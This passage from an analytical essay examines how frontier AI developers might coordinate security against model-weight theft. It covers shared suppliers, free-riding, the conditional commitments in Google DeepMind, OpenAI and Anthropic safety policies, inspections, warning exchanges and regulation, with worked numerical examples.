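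Whether sharing a supplier is good or bad for the group depends on how much the developers' assets overlap. If their models are nearly equal, a 10% chance of losing all five through a shared supplier is much better than a 41% chance of losing at least one through separate suppliers. For customer data, sharing is no better on average, because each developer's loss adds to the total.

A shared supplier also weakens each developer's incentive to pay for security alone. Suppose a flaw at a supplier gives a thief a 5% chance each year of reaching all five developers, and each would lose $1 billion. Repairing the flaw is worth $50 million a year to each developer and $250 million to the five together. If the repair costs $60 million a year, no developer will pay for it alone, though splitting the bill equally would cost each only $12 million. Each would prefer that the others pay, which is a free-rider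 problem, even if the same developers face a coordination problem over their own defences.

Attackers share suppliers too. Anthropic found that some of the fraudulent accounts Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When one service sells access to many distillers, distillation attempts against different developers can rise and fall together, even if those developers share no supplier.

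### What the ranges imply

The table collects the values. The losses and the cost of protection are per developer, and harm to the public is not included.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that count | 2 | 4 | 9 | Test scores for the first two values, the senators' list for the third |
| Yearly breach risk of each | 2% | 10% | 40% | Judgement, loosely limited by the lack of confirmed thefts |
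| Yearly cost of protection | $20 million | $80 million | $1 billion | Judgement |
| Private loss | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion | Judgement |
| Shared loss | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion | Judgement, apart from the four-month lead |
| Overlap | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Follows from the two losses |

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their middle values. It assumes that breaches are independent, that protection removes all of a developer's risk, and that a rival's breach always causes the shared loss. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year. In the rows for overlap, the total loss stays at $1 billion.

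| Input changed | Value of protection if no rival invests | Value if all rivals invest | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 100 | Invests anyway |
| 2 developers | 95 | 100 | Invests anyway |
| 9 developers | 72 | 100 | Invests if four of its eight rivals do |
| Risk of 2% | 19 | 20 | Doesn't invest |
| Risk of 40% | 243 | 400 | Invests anyway |
| Cost of 20 | 86 | 100 | Invests anyway |
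| Cost of 1,000 | 86 | 100 | Doesn't invest |
| Private loss of 50 | 41 | 55 | Doesn't invest |
| Private loss of 5,000 | 536 | 550 | Invests anyway |
| Shared loss of 50 | 54 | 55 | Doesn't invest |
| Shared loss of 5,000 | 415 | 550 | Invests anyway |
| Overlap of 0.1 | 97 | 100 | Invests anyway |
| Overlap of 0.9 | 76 | 100 | Invests if one of its three rivals does |

Breach risk, cost and the size of the losses determine whether a developer wants protection at all, while the number of developers and the overlap determine whether its choice depends on its rivals. The number of developers and the overlap create a trap here only because the middle cost of 80 is close to the threshold of 86. In both rows where a developer now waits for its rivals, it would invest whatever they did if the cost were 50.

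A developer that doesn't invest may be free-riding, or protection may not be worth its price even to the group. With a private loss of 50, joint investment would save each developer 177 at a cost of 80, so all the developers would gain from an enforceable agreement to invest. In the other three rows where the developer doesn't invest, joint investment would cost each developer more than it saved.

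A developer that would otherwise invest in security may not do so if part of its risk comes through a shared supplier. If half of its 10% risk comes that way, its own measures are worth at most 50, and it won't pay 80 for them even if all its rivals invest. An analyst who counts the whole 10% as the developer's own would wrongly expect it to invest.

Several inputs can also change together, most likely when developers consider protection against states. This protection costs more, the risk it removes may be higher, and a quiet theft by a spy agency causes mostly shared losses. With four developers, a risk of 40%, a private loss of $500 million and a shared loss of $5 billion, protection is worth $632 million a year to a developer if no rival invests and $2.2 billion if all of them do. If it costs $1 billion, a developer invests only if at least two of its three rivals do. So developers may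 already be willing to pay for protection against criminals, but go without protection against states because each is waiting for others to invest.

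## Making security depend on what other developers do

A developer that would pay for protection against state attackers only if its rivals did too can say so publicly. A promise to adopt a measure if, or as long as, others do is a conditional commitment. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both written something like one into their safety policies. Depending on its wording, a promise to match rivals can raise every developer's security to the level of the best-protected, or give them all an excuse to stay at the level of the worst.

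### Google DeepMind's condition

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one developer's measures do much less for society if the others don't adopt them. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published the same day, said the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

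The framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. Version 2.0 recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with mass-casualty weapons or serious hacking, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can do all of that research at a competitive cost. It added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4.

The overview of version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, no longer contains the words "may depend". But version 3.0 lets the company accept a model's security as adequate on several grounds, including that the model has the recommended level of security, that its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles, or that the benefits of publishing its weights outweigh the risks. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps these grounds.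 The company can therefore still secure its models less if other developers do, although it writes that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

This makes sense as a best response to rivals with weaker security, but it causes problems when several developers reason this way. Suppose two developers with equally good models both have SL3, and both have policies that recommend SL4 but accept whatever level the other has. Each can justify staying at SL3 because the other is there, and neither breaks its policy. If one moves to SL4, the other can no longer use this justification unless a third developer is still at SL3. The framework doesn't specify whether a model's security has to match that of all similar models or only some of them.

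The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It could still lower them to just above the weakest in the industry.

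### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's policy originally didn't depend on what other developers did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, replaced that promise with one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

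The lists differ most on security. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends roughly SL4 across the industry. Anthropic's own plan for these models includes ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, central logs of all critical development work, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews, but it doesn't name a security level. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the research projects.

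An appendix then commits Anthropic to respond to its competitors in three situations.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
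| There is strong evidence that all competitors who have, or will soon have, such a model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protective measure, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

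These promises don't require Anthropic to delay if several developers have highly capable models and one of them is badly protected, even though a thief would then have an easy target. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Broadly, this means the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though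 it was uncertain about this. Because the appendix applies to models that Anthropic has developed or is about to develop, the promises may be close to taking effect.

### What different promises would achieve

Suppose three developers are at SL2, SL3 and SL4. If each promises to match the best of the others, all three end up at SL4. If each promises only to match the weakest, the two stronger ones can drop to SL2. If each keeps adjusting to the average of the other two, they converge on SL3. Anthropic's promise to meet or exceed its competitors encourages higher security, whereas Google DeepMind can meet its test without changing its security level.

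The number of rivals that must act first matters as much as the security level. Suppose five developers are deciding whether to adopt SL4. Some will adopt it unconditionally, and the rest have each promised to adopt it once the same given number of rivals have. The table shows how many unconditional adopters are needed for all five to adopt.

| Promise made by the rest | Unconditional adopters needed |
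|---|---|
| "We will adopt SL4 once all the others have" | 4 |
| "We will adopt SL4 once two others have" | 2 |
| "We will adopt SL4 once one other has" | 1 |
| "We will adopt SL4 once all five of us have signed this promise" | 0 |

Anthropic's promise to match competitors once all of them are well protected resembles the most demanding of these. If every developer made this promise, they could all keep it by doing nothing. The condition is easier to meet when only two developers have highly capable models, since each waits for just one other, and harder to meet as more developers catch up.

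If a promise takes effect only once enough developers have signed it, nobody has to go first, and a developer that signs loses nothing if the others refuse. Many treaties work this way, requiring a set number of countries to ratify them. If all five developers must sign, a single refusal blocks the arrangement, so the signatories might prefer to require only four. They would then have to decide whether SL4 is worth its cost when a thief could still steal from the fifth.

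A binding conditional promise can even overcome free-riding. In the earlier example where each of two measures did half the job, suppose A binds itself to adopt its measure if and only if B does. B can then no longer leave the work to A. B gets a payoff of 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back, so it adopts.

A then has a reason to cheat, because secretly dropping its measure would raise its payoff from 2 to 4 a year. Suppose B gives up its measure as soon as it finds out, leaving both with nothing. In an arrangement meant to last three years, A gets 6 if it keeps its word and 4 for each year it cheats undetected, so it gains by cheating if B takes more than 18 months to notice. To deter cheating, B also has to be able to withdraw its measure, which is easier with rules that slow down research than with a building it has already paid for.

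### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic defends its move to conditional promises with a collective-action argument. If one developer stops to build protections while others continue with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

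Critics can answer that the old promise put useful pressure on the company, because managers who must stop training unless security is ready have a strong reason to get it ready. Anthropic describes this kind of pressure as a past success of its policy and hopes that published goals will have the same effect, but it also writes that the goals are not hard commitments. Missing a goal is embarrassing, but that is a much smaller penalty than having to stop training.

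An unconditional promise also reassures rivals. In the earlier case where a measure works only if everyone adopts it, a developer with three rivals had to be 91% sure that each would adopt it. If one rival makes an unconditional promise that everyone believes, the developer needs to be only 87% sure of each of the other two. Making that promise conditional raises the figure back to 91%. Critics are therefore right that version 3 gives rivals less reassurance, but the loss is small in a group of four. If only two developers mattered, the unconditional promise would have removed all doubt.

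The old promise also reassured rivals only to the extent that they believed it. A company may well drop an expensive promise when the time comes to keep it, and a conditional promise commits the company to less. But Anthropic can also rewrite its conditions. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although most of the changes after version 3.0 were small.

Version 3 does make it harder for Anthropic to lower its standards quietly. If the company decides to go ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must discuss how its protections compare with its competitors'.

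Anthropic's actions since then support both sides. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Six weeks is almost as long as the median lead at the frontier has lasted, so this was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without an agreement that rivals would do the same.

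Yet Anthropic still does much less alone than it would like all developers to do together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

### Moving first

A developer that moves first can solve a coordination failure if its rivals see the move and want to follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good practices also spread through hiring. When recruits say they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. This gives rivals a private reason to copy the practice, so in principle even a company that would otherwise free-ride would adopt it.

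thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts people. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful models at the same time, and that rivals copy that too. Amodei acknowledges the tension. A leading company can pull others up with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

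Strict security is hard to spread through hiring, because researchers mostly experience it as less access to models and slower work. Some may choose a company because its rules are looser. Customers with secrets to protect are more likely to reward strict security, if they can tell which developer is better protected.

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, responded favourably within days (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Altman also pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

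This episode shows that a visible first move can draw a quick promise in return. But admitting a few examiners probably costs far less than reaching SL4, and outsiders can easily check whether the examiners are there, so the episode is weak evidence that rivals would match a costly and largely hidden investment. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A leader benefits if everyone slows down and the ranking stays the same, so rivals have reason to be suspicious of its proposals.

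### A common minimum standard

A shared standard helps developers coordinate because each knows what to expect of the others. It solves free-riding only if a developer that falls short loses more than it saves.

The hard part is agreeing on how reliable the protection should be. Developer C, the least willing of the three in the earlier example, preferred 50% reliability. If A, B and C already have that, C will reject anything higher unless somebody pays it to accept. If they would otherwise have no common protection, C gains from any standard up to about 80%, although it would bargain for 50%. Developers may therefore agree more easily on a demanding standard for a threat that nobody has defended against yet, such as a determined state, than for one where the less willing developers already have the protection they want.

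Developers also need a standard they all interpret the same way, which the two published policies make difficult. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels as statements of goals and principles, without adopting RAND's lists of concrete measures. Anthropic has stopped listing the controls that future models will need and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. That flexibility suits a company deciding for itself, but two companies with quite different defences could both sincerely claim to have matched each other. Compliance with RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would be easier to compare.

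A standard fails if developers meet its wording but neglect whatever it leaves out. It can also discourage developers from exceeding it, because one that already meets it can cite its compliance when asked to do more.

### Checking rivals without exposing their defences

Every agreement of this kind depends on developers being able to check each other. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause in development would require the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had complied. Security is especially hard to prove because a developer would have to show its rivals details that would also help a thief.

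An inspector can see the details and publish only a judgement. Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its risk reports could be a model. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. It receives an almost unredacted report and has 30 days to comment publicly. It can't reveal confidential information, but it can say whether the missing parts matter to its disagreements with the company.

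An inspector that depends on a company for access can still disagree with it in public. METR used private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

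But readers have to trust such an inspector. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the company's redactions made a related METR report on the speed of its research harder to check. He defended the redactions partly by arguing that full details would show other companies how to go faster. The same argument applies to a security report, because full details could show thieves where to look.

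Inspections are also slow. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Inspecting four developers one after another at that pace would take 44 weeks, and the leading developer might change six times in that period. Inspectors would need to work at all four at once, which embedded evaluators could do if their job included security.

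Imperfect inspections can still help. In the earlier example, a developer with three rivals invests only if it is at least 75% sure that all three will adopt a measure. Suppose it is initially 70% sure of each, and so only 34% sure of all three. An inspector then passes all three. If the inspector always passes companies that have adopted the measure and wrongly passes one in five that haven't, the developer becomes 92% sure of each rival and 78% sure of all three, so it invests. If the inspector wrongly passes half of those that haven't, the developer is only 56% sure of all three and doesn't invest.

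The inspector must also decide how much to publish. Thieves could use a list of who passed to choose their targets. Under the weakest-link rule, though, developers mainly need to know whether everyone passed, so the inspector could announce only that. If a company failed, the inspector could tell it privately and give it time to fix the problem. But the other developers wouldn't know which company had failed, so one that never intended to comply could avoid blame for a while.

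Mock attacks are a useful addition to checklists. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. An inspector could hire a team to try to steal such decoys from every developer, leaving real models untouched, and report only whether the team succeeded and whether the developer noticed.

### Helping the weakest developer

If the least secure developer finds a measure too expensive even when everyone else adopts it, the others can pay for it or share their tools, as A and B could with C. They can fund the defences without having to see them by paying only after a successful inspection.

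Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better security measure if it can do so at comparable or lower cost. A rival that shares a tested tool makes that condition much easier to meet. For a developer with a similar promise, cheaper security would therefore also create an obligation to adopt it.

Such help can backfire, because staff at the weaker company learn how the stronger one protects itself, and they may be careless or take bribes. A neutral body could reduce this danger by publishing designs without revealing who uses them, much as the SL5 Task Force does with its draft standard. Another risk is that a flaw in a shared tool, like a flaw in a shared supplier, exposes every user.

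### Exchanging warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for safety, and developers can use it to share information about threats. Such warnings mainly help against an attacker who tries one company after another.

Suppose a thief tries each of five developers in turn, with a 10% chance of success at each. The chance of at least one theft is 41%. Now suppose that developers detect half of the failed attempts and immediately warn the others, and that a warning cuts the thief's chance at each remaining developer to 2%. The chance of at least one theft falls to 23%, and no developer has to adopt an expensive new measure or wait for its rivals to do so.

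Since sending a warning takes little effort, free-riding should be less of a problem than with weight security. The main drawback is that a warning reveals that the sender was attacked, and perhaps how. The Forum could reduce this by removing the sender's name. The Forum can't easily tell when a member keeps quiet, but if a later victim finds traces of the same attacker elsewhere, an investigator could compare the dates of those traces with each company's records.

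The exchange does little against an undetected spy, and developers outside it don't receive the warnings. The warnings also come too late if the thief attacks all five on the same day.

### Refusing to deal with outsiders

Kunreuther and Heal suggested that an association of airlines could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines outside the group. Refusing a bag removes the danger to an airline, but AI developers who refuse to deal with a developer outside their group would still be exposed to a thief who steals from it, so their refusal can work only as a penalty.

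It makes more sense for the members to withhold something C wants that doesn't affect its security, such as joint research or business contracts, than to stop sharing warnings or security tools. Losing those would make C easier to rob. Suppose it lowers C's reliability from 50% to 40%. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's reliability falls to 40%, and A alone loses 2. In the earlier example, moving from 50% to 90% costs C 0.81 more than it gains, so C will move only if membership is worth more than 0.81 to it.

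Membership might also lower the cost of security. Anthropic writes that developers under a credible common safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. They could then concentrate on defending against outsiders. But an employee who would sell secrets to a fellow member may be just as willing to sell them to a foreign government.

This remedy works well against free-riding because it penalizes developers who hold back on security, and members can use the same inspections to decide whom to admit. It fails against a company that doesn't need the other members. It is also legally risky, because competition law limits boycotts by rival companies. Large customers have more freedom to apply similar pressure. For example, a government could buy only from developers who pass an inspection, which would require no agreement among competitors.

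### When promises are not enough

Where these arrangements fail, the law can replace trust by making it more expensive to neglect security than to provide it. InfoCom reports Amodei's argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He proposes mandatory testing, with powers to block a model whose capabilities exceed its protections, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they follow the new rules. OpenAI has also argued that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the two-developer example, a company gains 2 by free-riding, so a regulator that catches half of all offenders would need a fine above 4. Liability could make companies take account of harm to outsiders, but if several have nearly equal models, victims may be unable to prove whose model the thief used. A tax based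 on each developer's breach risk avoids that problem, though someone still has to estimate the risk. None of these measures works on a developer in a country that won't enforce them.
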